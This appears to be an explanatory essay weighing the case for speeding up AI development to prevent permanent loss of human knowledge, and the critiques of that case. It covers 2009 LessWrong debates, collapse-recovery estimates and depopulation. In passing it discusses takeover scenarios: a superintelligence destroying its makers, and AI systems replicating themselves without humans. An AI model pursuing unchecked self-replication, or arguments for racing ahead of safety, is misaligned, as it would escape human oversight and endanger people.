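# Should AI be hastened to save human knowledge? The argument for acceleration and the case against racing

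## What is the argument for hastening AI to save human knowledge?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that takes intelligence when people do it. Some writers want it to advance as fast as possible because they fear that civilisation could break down, or quietly stall, and never get back what it once knew. They think powerful AI would prevent this. Their critics reply that the same AI could destroy humanity, and that rushing makes this more likely. The argument for speed appears most plainly in two June 2009 discussions on LessWrong, a web forum about human reasoning and the future of AI.

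### The terms

Strong AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the writers below call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in every field. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. On LessWrong in 2009, people called an aligned strong AI "Friendly AI" and an unaligned one "unfriendly AI". Their stock example of unfriendly AI was a machine that, without malice, turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goals happen to specify them.

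An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the term, told the online magazine UnHerd that it covers both extinction and permanent confinement to a radically worse state, such as a surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow. He added that many collapses might not qualify, because civilisations have risen and fallen before.

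Extinction leaves no survivors, but collapse, the breakdown of industrial civilisation, leaves people who may rebuild. Stagnation, a long halt or decline in knowledge and technology without a sudden disaster, may also end. The argument for haste requires a permanent loss of knowledge, after which humanity never regains its former technological level, rather than a setback lasting a few centuries.

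### The librarian of 3009

*Why safety is not safe*, a LessWrong essay by the user rwallace, opens with a short story. In the year 3009, a librarian travels by horse and cart. He has read about an age when people planned to sail to the stars, in a crumbling copy of an ancient book, and he wants to know what ended it. A global catastrophe should have left traces in the ground, but there are none. He dies in bed forty years later without an answer. Much later, the ageing sun changes the climate, and humanity goes extinct like any other species, having never left the Earth.

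The story has no villain, which rwallace considered realistic. Human minds evolved to notice leopards and enemy tribesmen because people could do something about those dangers. As a result, rwallace argued, people react strongly to the violence that new technology might cause but barely perceive the danger of lacking it.

As evidence, rwallace cited Ming China. In the 15th century, Chinese ocean-going ships were arguably still better than anything Europe could build, and fleets under Admiral Zheng He reached East Africa. By the 16th century, the fleets had vanished. The immediate cause was political, but rwallace wrote that there was still no consensus on the underlying cause. China had continued to flourish after war, plague and famine, yet something far less visible ended its advance. Europe seems to have avoided the same fate because it was divided into rival states.

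This led rwallace to the essay's central idea, that when one civilisation faltered, there had always been an "outside", another civilisation that carried on. Globalisation may soon leave no outside. The remedy is to create a new one by settling the solar system and then the galaxy, which rwallace thought possible within the century if progress continued as fast as it could. The chance might not last, and nobody can know when it will end or whether it would return. Losing it might even be the final step of the Great Filter, the hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading between the stars.

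The Chinese case supports part of this argument, since it shows that politics can end a line of progress with no disaster in sight. But China lost a programme of voyages, which is much less than the knowledge behind a civilisation. The case also can't show what happens when there are no other societies outside the one that stagnates, because in 1500 there were. A commenter under the essay replied that groups do get stuck for long periods, but that stagnation is unlikely without a totalitarian world government. The disagreement is about the effect of globalisation. Shared trade and technology could make all countries fail together, or rival states could keep competing, so that some progress even if others stagnate.

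In the essay, rwallace argued for technology in general and spaceflight in particular, and never mentioned AI. The connection to AI came from a dispute already under way elsewhere on the site.

### The quarrel over EURISKO

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for improving itself. He won a wargame tournament with its help. Lenat never released the source code, but others eventually found it in public archives.

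*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) began as a programmer's call for volunteers to build an open version of EURISKO. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and an early writer on the dangers of AI, was glad that EURISKO's code was unpublished. He thought building an aligned AI would take a precise theory of how an intelligence can safely modify itself. He believed that throwing together whatever worked until the program became smart enough to take off on its own would lead to "shattered planets" if anyone pursued it far enough.

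In rwallace's view, this warning was itself the danger. Humanity was living on one small planet with a dwindling resource base, and everyone was within weapon range of everyone else. Escaping this position would take more advanced technology, which would require software "smart enough to help us deal with complexity". If the best programmers came to fear building anything ambitious, humanity might waste its only chance. rwallace imagined a young researcher who might have rebuilt EURISKO and learned something crucial from it, but who now worries about blowing up the world and reconsiders a job offer from a video game company.

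rwallace wanted to fill part of the wide gap between the software of the day and human-level AI. Building human-level AI itself in the near future was "neither necessary nor possible", rwallace wrote in the same thread. Such doubt was common in 2009. To reassure worried readers, another commenter pointed to a respected 2005 conference paper that used a simulated monkey in a five-by-five playroom as its test.

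In *All of rhollerith's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, rhollerith asked how more advanced technology would reduce the danger from weapons by more than it increased it, and whether civilisation really needed smarter software to cope with complexity. Good science often reduces complexity, rhollerith argued, and once Newton had a correct theory of motion, people could throw away almost every earlier book on the subject. rhollerith's main objection was that the dangers rwallace described were slow, some of them on geological timescales, while careless AI research might wipe out civilisation within 30, 50 or 100 years, so it seemed unwise to increase a fast danger in order to reduce a slow one.

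In reply, rwallace conceded that humanity would still exist in a century, barring something like a large asteroid, but argued that the window for scientific progress might close. Environments that favour such progress are rarer and more fleeting than civilisations, and the easily reached fossil fuels that helped to start industry are largely gone, so restarting it might be harder. This answers the point about speed, because a slow decline can still have an early point of no return. It leaves open whether the window is closing, since rwallace offered a judgement of what was "quite possible" but no estimate.

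A different participant, asciilifeform, called for strong AI itself. In *All of asciilifeform's Comments + Replies*, asciilifeform argued that resource depletion was "as real and immediate as gravity", while a disaster caused by AI was entirely hypothetical. If strong AI did not arrive before cheap oil ran out, the species was finished, and aligned AI would never exist unless somebody first cobbled together a strong AI before the oil crisis. In asciilifeform's view, somebody would do so because AI, like nuclear weapons, was an inevitable technology. Separately from this argument, asciilifeform also liked the idea of AI as humanity's successor. When other commenters repeatedly asked for a date, asciilifeform recommended reading Dmitry Orlov, a writer who predicts the collapse of the United States, and gave no estimate more precise than "possibly within our lifetimes".

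### The argument step by step

Neither rwallace nor asciilifeform set the case out in order. Put together, their comments yield this:

1. Humanity may lose its knowledge for good, through collapse or stagnation.
2. Strong AI would prevent that loss.
3. Strong AI will come anyway, so holding back only postpones it.
4. The danger of permanent loss during a delay outweighs the danger that haste adds.
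5. Therefore people should build strong AI as fast as they can.

The fear of permanent loss comes from rwallace's essay, while the trust in strong AI to prevent that loss and the belief that it is coming regardless are asciilifeform's. A reader can share rwallace's worry about closing windows of opportunity without accepting any claim about AI. Better energy supplies, archives or space settlements might also prevent the loss, and rwallace's own remedy was to settle space.

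The premises also conflict somewhat. If strong AI is bound to come, no collapse can prevent it, and the fear of permanent loss becomes much less urgent. The claim of inevitability therefore has to mean that strong AI will come unless civilisation fails first. In that case, hastening AI avoids only the risk of loss during the years it cuts from the wait. Someone who expects strong AI within a few decades anyway should not count a thousand years of possible decline as a reason for haste.

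The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison in premise 4, which a commenter on *Why safety is not safe* called largely an empirical matter. If the first strong AI can quickly go from modest to overwhelming ability, getting that system exactly right matters more than anything else, but if the future holds ordinary space settlement and negligible danger from AI, speed matters most. Another commenter, taking up rwallace's metaphor, said people should "check what floor it's on" before running harder towards a window.

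A critic in the EURISKO thread suggested that action would be basically futile if unfriendly AI and the suppression of progress were both real dangers, but rwallace disagreed and proposed putting all available resources into Friendly AI "as reliably and quickly as possible". The work would proceed in stages, with early systems of low intelligence and crude safeguards helping to design better safeguards for the next. This position is stronger than plain haste and more demanding, because the safeguards have to keep pace with the intelligence at every stage and can't be skipped for speed.

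### One in 50,000

A critic in the EURISKO thread also tried to estimate how likely rwallace's position was to be right. The critic complained that it required too many things to be true at once, broke it into six steps, and gave each a probability that the critic considered generous. In the table, "recursive self-improvement" means an AI improving its own design, the improved version doing the same, and so on.

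| What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|
| Progress depends crucially on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Near-future human-level AI is neither dangerous nor possible | 0.9 |
| Somebody working on such AI is nevertheless crucial to those breakthroughs | 0.1 |
| Worry about unfriendly AI puts that person off | 0.01 |
| The window for scientific progress is short | 0.05 |

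The top three figures multiply to 0.405, so the position is still fairly plausible at that point. The other three reduce the product to 0.0405, then 0.000405, then about 0.00002, or roughly 1 in 50,000. Another comment in the thread had suggested that a danger deserves somebody's attention at 1 in 10,000, and rwallace's figure is below that.

The exercise is useful for identifying the main source of doubt. Almost all of the doubt is about whether fear of AI will drive away an irreplaceable person during a brief window. The critic found this hard to believe because a problem of such size attracts many kinds of talent, and because science had been advancing steadily with little sign of a break.

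The final figure deserves much less trust. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent. Otherwise each step needs its probability given that the earlier ones are true, and some of these steps clearly depend on each other. A movement strong enough to scare researchers away could also bring in laws that shorten the window, so anyone who accepts the fifth step should raise the probability of the sixth. The result is also very sensitive to guesses that nobody can check. Changing the last three figures to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, none of them outlandish, makes the answer about 1 in 250.

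The product, 1 in 50,000, is the probability of one story about one kind of lost researcher, but rwallace had other routes to the same outcome in mind. In later comments in *All of rwallace's Comments + Replies*, rwallace feared regulation that would end progress entirely, and predicted that a serious attempt to stop AI would also stop progress in computers. Each route adds its own probability to the total, so if regulation alone had a 1 in 200 chance of ruining the future, the 1 in 50,000 would hardly matter. Dividing a single version of a claim into enough steps can make any claim look absurd, including predictions that AI will destroy the world.

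This well-known estimate is also limited because it addresses only whether worry about unfriendly AI will cost humanity its future. One of its six steps is that near-future human-level AI is neither dangerous nor possible, but anyone who wants to hasten strong AI to rescue civilisation has to believe that it is possible. The estimate therefore has almost no bearing on asciilifeform's version of the argument.

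The commenter who proposed the 1 in 10,000 threshold also offered a better test. Let R be the case in which fear of AI suppresses the progress that humanity needs, and E the case in which unfriendly AI is a real threat. If only one of them can be true and action works equally well against either, then campaigning against caution makes sense only if R is more probable than E. A small probability for R therefore doesn't settle the question without an estimate for E, which the table does not give.

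### Never building it at all

A more recent, related argument starts from the definition of existential risk. If permanently destroying humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe, and if humanity can reach most of its potential only with strong AI, then never developing strong AI would be an existential catastrophe. People might live in tolerable comfort for a very long time and still forgo nearly everything they could have had. In 2009, asciilifeform already called the failure to populate the planet with "the highest achievable intelligence" an immediate existential risk.

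Bostrom holds a milder view. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* recounts that the first four-fifths of his UnHerd interview dealt with existential risk. In the last fifth, he raised the unlikely but real possibility that humanity would become too afraid of AI and never build AGI, which would be a tragedy.

Even if a great future requires strong AI, which is a large assumption, that is only an argument against a permanent ban. A civilisation that waits fifty years and then builds strong AI safely would keep almost all of its long-run potential, while one that builds it badly may keep none. To argue for haste on these grounds, someone would have to show that a temporary halt is likely to become permanent.

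rwallace believed this, writing that "There are no small pauses in progress" and that after China gave up its fleets, they did not sail again twenty years later, or two hundred. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* makes a related argument with newer examples. Governments have restricted human cloning and the editing of heritable human genes, and nobody knows whether they will ever lift those restrictions. The paper argues that there is a "considerable chance" of an indefinite ban on AI in all but name. These precedents show that a halt can last, but they are a weaker guide to AI, because few companies or armies would gain much from cloned people and a great many expect to gain from AI.

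## How likely is humanity to lose its knowledge for good?

Neither rwallace nor asciilifeform put a number on the loss they feared. To estimate it, let c be the yearly chance of collapse, u the chance that the survivors never recover, and s the yearly chance that humanity enters a stagnation it never leaves. The yearly chance of permanent loss is then about

c × u + s

Fears about the fall of civilisation are usually about c alone. But if survivors nearly always rebuilt, permanent loss would be rare even if collapses were quite common.

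### How often might civilisation collapse?

Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability. Forecasters instead break a possible disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities of each. In October 2022, during the war in Ukraine, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a 30% chance that Russia would launch a nuclear strike in Ukraine, 80% that NATO would then respond with conventional force, and 70% that this would escalate to all-out nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of all-out nuclear war. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon within a year and a 10% chance that nuclear use would spread beyond Ukraine if that happened, for a 1.6% chance of both. Van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised both forecasts in their newsletter on existential risk.

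Most of the tenfold gap comes from the chance of escalation, which Tegmark put at 56% (his last two steps combined) and Samotsvety at 10%. The absence of such a war since then hardly helps to choose between the forecasts, because even Tegmark's figures left an 83% chance of avoiding one. Both forecasts also apply to a crisis and would be too high for a quiet year.

Nobody has fought an all-out nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. If the yearly chance of one had been 4% throughout, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 4%. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been 44%, and at 0.1%, 92%. The record therefore makes very high yearly rates implausible but does little to narrow down the lower ones.

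A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing civilisation to collapse, because industry could survive in countries that nobody attacked. Engineered pandemics could also cause a collapse, but there is even less history from which to estimate that risk. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, an essay on what might follow a global disaster, assumes a 0.2% annual chance of a catastrophe that returns civilisation to an earlier stage of technology, but only as an illustrative figure.

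### Too few people to learn from

A society can lose knowledge without dying out. The best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the islanders then gradually lost some of their most useful skills. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 seven thousand years ago and by 15 to 1 three thousand years later. Bone tools then disappear from the record, as do fish bones, although fish had once supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

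Henrich's explanation is about copying. Suppose each learner imitates the most skilled person around. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few learners, by luck or experiment, do better than their teacher, and the next generation imitates them. A large group will probably contain somebody like that, while a small group may not, and then the skill slips a little each generation. In Henrich's equation, the average change in skill per generation is

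Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and β is how widely the copies vary. For a skill with α/β = 7, the threshold is about 620 learners, and for a harder one with α/β = 8 it is about 1,670. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 people who could learn a given skill. A group that size would have kept the easier skill and slowly lost the harder one.

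Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the history. They wrote that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make. (Henrich described the canoes as crude rafts that swimmers had to tow, while Vaesen and colleagues described them as seaworthy boats.) They also objected that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that only two of eight adequate tests supported a link between population and complex culture.

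Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They pointed out that if people mostly copy their parents and only occasionally copy the best practitioner, change slows but the threshold stays the same. They added that a census is a poor measure of N because neighbouring groups learn from each other. Vaesen himself had earlier found, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), that Henrich's model largely withstood tests with other assumptions. But Henrich and colleagues deferred their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper, so their reply left the objection about bone points unanswered.

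Individual studies conflict on whether larger populations build up more knowledge. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 small farming and herding societies, larger populations had richer toolkits regardless of the risk of food shortages. But in the experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, chains of people tried to improve paper planes, and the planes flew further over the generations only if each learner saw a single predecessor's work. Learners who saw the work of two or four predecessors may have had too much to remember.

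Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking society loses its hardest skills. The mechanism is still plausible, and it can operate in a large population because it depends on how many people practise a particular skill. In a world of eight billion, that may be a few dozen.

### When the teachers retire

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied such a skill, the design of nuclear weapons. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, they separated explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in a file, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one,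 nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense.

They drew part of their evidence from the first atomic bomb. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

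A secret American experiment offers weaker evidence for the opposite view than it seems to. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they didn't have to build the bomb, and Los Alamos had needed thousands of people for that. They had also trained as physicists in a country full of physicists, which survivors of a collapse could not count on.

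The closest thing to a real test is Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads. The government closed the plant that made it, at least partly because it is extremely hazardous. In 2000 officials decided to make it again for the W76 warhead. By then most of the people who had run the original process were gone, and engineers had to reconstruct it from historical records and build a new facility, according to a 2009 Los Alamos article that The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes. The records were poor, as Godsberg noted at the time in *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. The main technical problem involved an impurity, a detail that Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* highlighted. The old process had depended on a contaminant in one of the ingredients. The original workers never knew it mattered, and the modern process removed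 it.

No archive could have prevented that, because people can't write down what they don't know. The engineers did solve the problem, and the government told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. A rich country at peace had lost a skill because a plant closed and some workers retired. It recovered the skill within about a decade because it had money, chemists and a working industry. Survivors of a collapse would have to recover thousands of such skills at once without any of these.

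### Books, scrap and missing parts

Survivors of a collapse would have books. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied recovery from collapse with support from the Forethought Foundation, counted 2.6 million libraries in the world. About 80,000 are in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. In a dry climate, books and microfiche can last for centuries. Survivors could learn germ theory, crop rotation, and basic physics and chemistry from a shelf of them. Rodriguez expected much of the tacit knowledge in medicine and science to be harder to recover. Anything stored only on hard drives would probably be lost first, since reading it takes electricity and a working computer.

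Rodriguez also gave two counterexamples. Islanders in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations, and most of the world stopped building in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon stood in Rome for anyone to inspect. She thought that books would prevent such losses next time, but the Roman engineer Vitruvius had described how to make concrete with volcanic ash, and copies of his book survived. A recipe is useful only to readers who want to use it, know what the ingredients are and can get them.

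The hardest part may be getting hold of materials and tools. To keep a car running, survivors would eventually need new tyres, which require rubber from the tropics, sulphur to harden it, and trade to bring the two together. Precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, so Rodriguez advised survivors to scavenge one and use it to cut more. Scrap iron and steel would help a great deal, because they can last for a very long time and melting them down is much easier than smelting ore. Hobbyists have repeatedly built whole metalworking shops from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

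### Would the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez based her estimate on the worst collapse she found plausible, in which people go back to hunting and gathering and would have to invent farming and industry again.

Farming looks easier to develop than industry. Several isolated societies took up farming independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which suggests that it mostly requires a stable climate. Industry began only once, in 18th-century Britain, and then spread before anyone else could have invented it separately. Some historians think that Rome, or China under the Song dynasty, came close, while others think that Britain had a rare mixture of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention, and a single case isn't enough to tell who is right. Rodriguez took 10,000 years as her best guess for the average wait between farming and industry, and 90,000 years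 as a pessimistic one.

She then asked how much faster survivors would be than their ancestors, since they would start with the remains of a modern world.

| What changes the speed of recovery | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer resources, but leftover materials | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
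| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing the waits by these totals gives 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 years on the pessimistic one. Finally, Rodriguez compared those times with the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid, kills everyone first. Her percentages fit a formula in which rebuilding comes first with probability E / (E + R), where R is the average number of years until rebuilding and E the average number until natural extinction. Judging by how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. With E at 870,000 years and R between about 100 and 30,000, the chance of recovery is 97% to 99.99%.

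Those numbers are less certain than they look. Rodriguez called the largest factor in the table, surviving institutions, very speculative. Without it, the total speed-up is between 0.5 and 9, the pessimistic wait rises to as much as 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery falls to 84%. The extinction rate matters even more. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is consistent with rates up to 1 in 14,000 a year, and at that rate the low end of Rodriguez's pessimistic range for the chance of recovery is 32%. That rate is an upper bound on natural risk, though, and the true rate is probably well below it.

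A deeper weakness is that the formula counts extinction as the only way survivors can fail. It assumes that industry will return given enough time, so it hardly covers the horse-and-cart world of rwallace's librarian. Rodriguez listed several ways that world could come about, including a food trap in which farmers grow just enough to live on and dare not risk a harvest on a new method. By the time she published the work in 2022, she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming far harder for hundreds of thousands of years. She also warned that the piece was a rough draft and that parts of it were probably wrong.

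### Coal, ores and second chances

rwallace had worried that the fossil fuels which started industry were largely gone. For coal, at least, this is too gloomy. In 2018 a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850, and Rodriguez noted that digging there takes no very advanced technology. Charcoal could replace some of the coal, and water wheels and windmills could drive generators. Oil is a bigger problem, because much of what remains needs techniques such as fracking. Ethanol from crops would run engines, but only by using an immense amount of land.

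Her answer applies to a collapse that happens soon, because each decade of mining takes more of the easily mined coal. Rodriguez also doubted that there would be enough resources for many recoveries. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* starts from this doubt and suggests that the first civilisation to rebuild would probably have coal but that later ones might not. It also suggests that phosphorus reserves, needed for fertiliser, could run out around the second or third attempt. Old cars and buildings would supply metal for a while, though each round of recycling loses some.

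The essay treats history as movement between four states: pre-industrial, industrial, dangerous (able to destroy itself) and safe, which humanity reaches once it has settled other stars. From the dangerous state, civilisation can reach safety, go extinct, or collapse and begin again. The essay doesn't specify the probabilities, but invented ones can show how much a collapse might matter. Suppose that each civilisation has a 60% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse. If these odds never change and survivors always rebuild, a collapse only delays the outcome, and humanity has an 86% chance (60/70) of eventually reaching safety. Now suppose that every collapse halves the chance of safety and raises the chance of another collapse by the same number of percentage points, because the best resources are gone. After one collapse, the chance of ever reaching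 safety is about 45%.

So a collapse can do lasting damage even if the survivors recover all the lost knowledge. But this damage is to humanity's prospects rather than its knowledge, and should not count fully toward u. The halving is also a guess. Survivors might be more careful with dangerous technology than their ancestors were, as the essay acknowledges.

### Stagnation without a disaster

Population decline could end progress without a catastrophe. In the 115 richest countries, the average birth rate is 1.5 children for every two adults, according to Geruso and Spears, two economists at the University of Texas. China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and Japan's for longer. Their chapter *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) argues that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink humanity faster and further than most people realise, until it was small enough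 to be wiped out by a threat that a larger population could survive. The chapter projects about 30 billion future births in all, according to *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*.

Fewer people also means fewer researchers. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 that, in standard models, growth stops if the population keeps falling. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc 2023) lists this result among the reasons for concern. In a simple version of the model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to N / A^β, where N is now the number of researchers, A is the stock of useful ideas, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. There is good evidence that they do become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers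 as in the early 1970s.

If the number of researchers falls by a fraction n each year and knowledge is growing at rate g today, the stock of ideas levels off at (1 + βg/n)^(1/β) times its present size. A worldwide birth rate of 1.5 children per woman would eventually shrink the population by about 1% a year. With g also at 1% and β at 3, humanity would end up with 59% more useful knowledge than it has now, and then discover almost nothing more.

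In this model, progress stops but no knowledge is forgotten, so Jones's result alone doesn't imply the permanent loss that the argument for haste requires. For that, the population must fall so far that skills die with their last practitioners, which would take a long time. At 1.5 children for every two adults, eight billion people would need about 16 generations, or nearly 500 years, to become 80 million, roughly the population of Germany. Even then, 80 million people with libraries could maintain a great deal of knowledge and skill.

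Birth rates may not stay low for that long. Karpf complained in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* that Spears and Geruso dismiss out of hand the possibility that later generations will want more children. Spears and Geruso, as quoted in *Reason*, expect low rates to last because having a child means giving up more as the world grows richer and freer. But this reason weakens if stagnation makes the world poorer. Groups that have many children and pass on the habit would also make up a growing share of each generation. Even if the population falls, research need not fall with it, since a larger share of people could become researchers and machines could do some of the work.

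The likelihood of political stagnation, of the kind rwallace saw in Ming China, is harder to estimate. A world government that suppressed new ideas might cause it, but the suppression would have to last in every country at once, and no regime has come close to that.

### The yearly chance of permanent loss

The table combines these estimates, and its inputs are judgements rather than measurements. The middle value for collapse comes from multiplying an assumed 0.5% yearly chance of all-out nuclear war by an assumed one in five chance that such a war brings down industrial civilisation, then doubling the result to allow for pandemics and other causes. The middle value for s amounts to about a 1% chance that permanent stagnation begins within the next thousand years.

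| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse (c) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of never recovering (u) | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Yearly chance of permanent stagnation (s) | 0 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance of permanent loss (c × u + s) | 0.0002% | 0.011% | 0.31% |
| The same over 50 years | 0.01% | 0.5% | 14% |

The middle estimate is about 1 in 9,000 a year. The high estimate, about 1 in 320, requires pessimistic assumptions about every factor at once. The stagnation part of the risk is not spread evenly over time, because depopulation would do its damage centuries from now. It therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of waiting a few decades.

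Another difficulty with the multiplication is that c and u depend on each other. A collapse that leaves billions of people alive is more likely than one that leaves a few million, and much easier to recover from. Rodriguez's figures describe recovery from something close to the worst case, so applying them to every collapse overstates the danger. The middle value of 5% is still above her range because it allows for lasting climate damage, exhausted resources and the food trap, which her formula leaves out.

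The least known input is u. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war can draw on at least eight decades of experience and some debatable forecasts, but no industrial society has had to start again from nothing. Rodriguez's table implies a chance of failure anywhere from almost zero to about 95%, depending on the extinction rate and the time to rebuild. Raising the middle value from 5% to 50% would make permanent loss about nine times as likely, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

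## Would building strong AI sooner keep the knowledge safe?

The yearly chance of permanent loss is c × u + s, and strong AI might reduce any of the three. It could prevent the wars and pandemics that cause collapse (c), help survivors rebuild (u), or keep research going while the population shrinks (s). The case for haste holds only if at least one of these effects is large and AI doesn't raise the other numbers.

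### Storing, practising, defending, leaving

The simplest way AI could help keep knowledge safe is by storing it. An AI model is a long file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) compares weights with speech, writing and computer code. Computers can copy weights exactly, while an oral tradition vanishes once people stop repeating it. Unlike a book, a model can also answer questions about a particular case. A farmer could describe a sick goat and ask which nearby plants to try. The farmer would need electricity, a working computer and enough knowledge to spot a wrong answer that sounds confident.

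Robots controlled by strong AI could also keep practising skills that people have dropped, which no library can do. In Henrich's model, a machine that copied a skill exactly would reduce α, the loss in a typical copy, to zero, and the number of learners needed to maintain the skill would fall below one. But somebody has to teach the machine before the last practitioner retires, and companies will mostly pay for that where the skill makes money. Exact copying wouldn't have rescued Fogbank, because the machine would have had to notice that an ingredient had changed.

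Machine researchers could also make up for the falling number of human researchers in Jones's model. But strong AI could make political stagnation worse, because it would help a government that wanted to suppress new ideas watch everybody.

Pandemics are harder, because the ability to design a vaccine also helps someone design a pathogen. AI protects people from them only if defenders can use it faster than attackers can, and much of the defence, such as vaccine factories and indoor air cleaning systems, takes years to build. Settling space, rwallace's remedy, would also be slow. A colony is an "outside" only if it can survive without supplies from Earth, so it must make its own medicines, spare parts and chips. Even then it would not be safe from a hostile superintelligence, which could travel at least as well as the colonists.

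### A way out of the nuclear age

Arturo Macías made the fullest case that AI would protect humanity from war. In *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* (2023), he argued that nuclear weapons already put humanity in so much danger that developing AI probably lowers existential risk overall. After the Cold War, he watched trade grow and the great powers become less hostile. Then Russia and China changed course within about ten years, which convinced him that human institutions are too error-prone for a world with nuclear weapons.

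In his view, a superhuman AI would predict events better than people can and would have no national interests. Countries that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage. He wrote that we know for sure humans are badly aligned with each other, so humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that it assumes a nuclear war would kill everyone and gives no source, although about 40% of people would survive even under pessimistic scientific estimates. In a later exchange, Macías accepted that the first large nuclear war would not destroy humanity, but predicted that no open society would survive it and that after some 2,000 years people would again be deciding whether to allow AGI. When pressed for evidence of a general collapse, he called it too obvious to argue. His revised claim is much weaker than his original one.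 Two thousand years of misery would be horrifying, but by his own account humanity would recover its technology, so the loss would not be permanent.

Macías also argued that a civilisation that destroys itself with nuclear weapons goes silent, but an AI that destroys its makers should still spread between the stars, and nobody has seen one. A commenter named Wagner replied that nobody would see such an AI coming if it expanded at a good fraction of the speed of light. Wagner thought AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war, and would accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for more alignment research.

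The plan also requires every nuclear power to listen to the AI adviser, and a country that expects to lose its independence to a rival's AI may attack first. Macías doubted that AGI was close, which makes his other proposals more interesting. He suggested missile shields, synthetic food for a nuclear winter, and factories and small power plants spread out so widely that no city is worth bombing. He noted that AI could speed up all of these without becoming AGI.

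### What AI runs on

Most of these benefits depend on AI that keeps running. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of whether AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, using whatever robots and factories they had. She wrote that they clearly couldn't yet. Robots would have to maintain the power grid just to stop the AI from shutting down. To grow, the AI population would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. A collapse with survivors is a milder test, but it would disrupt many of the same activities.

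The etching alone is delicate, and almost any step can fail. According to University of Illinois course material, manufacturers coat a silicon crystal with a light-sensitive mask, use light to weaken the mask in bands a few molecules wide, wash the weak parts away and expose the bare silicon to a chemical. They repeat this with different patterns to build up the transistors. Most of the world's advanced chips also come from Taiwan, so a single war could cut off much of the supply.

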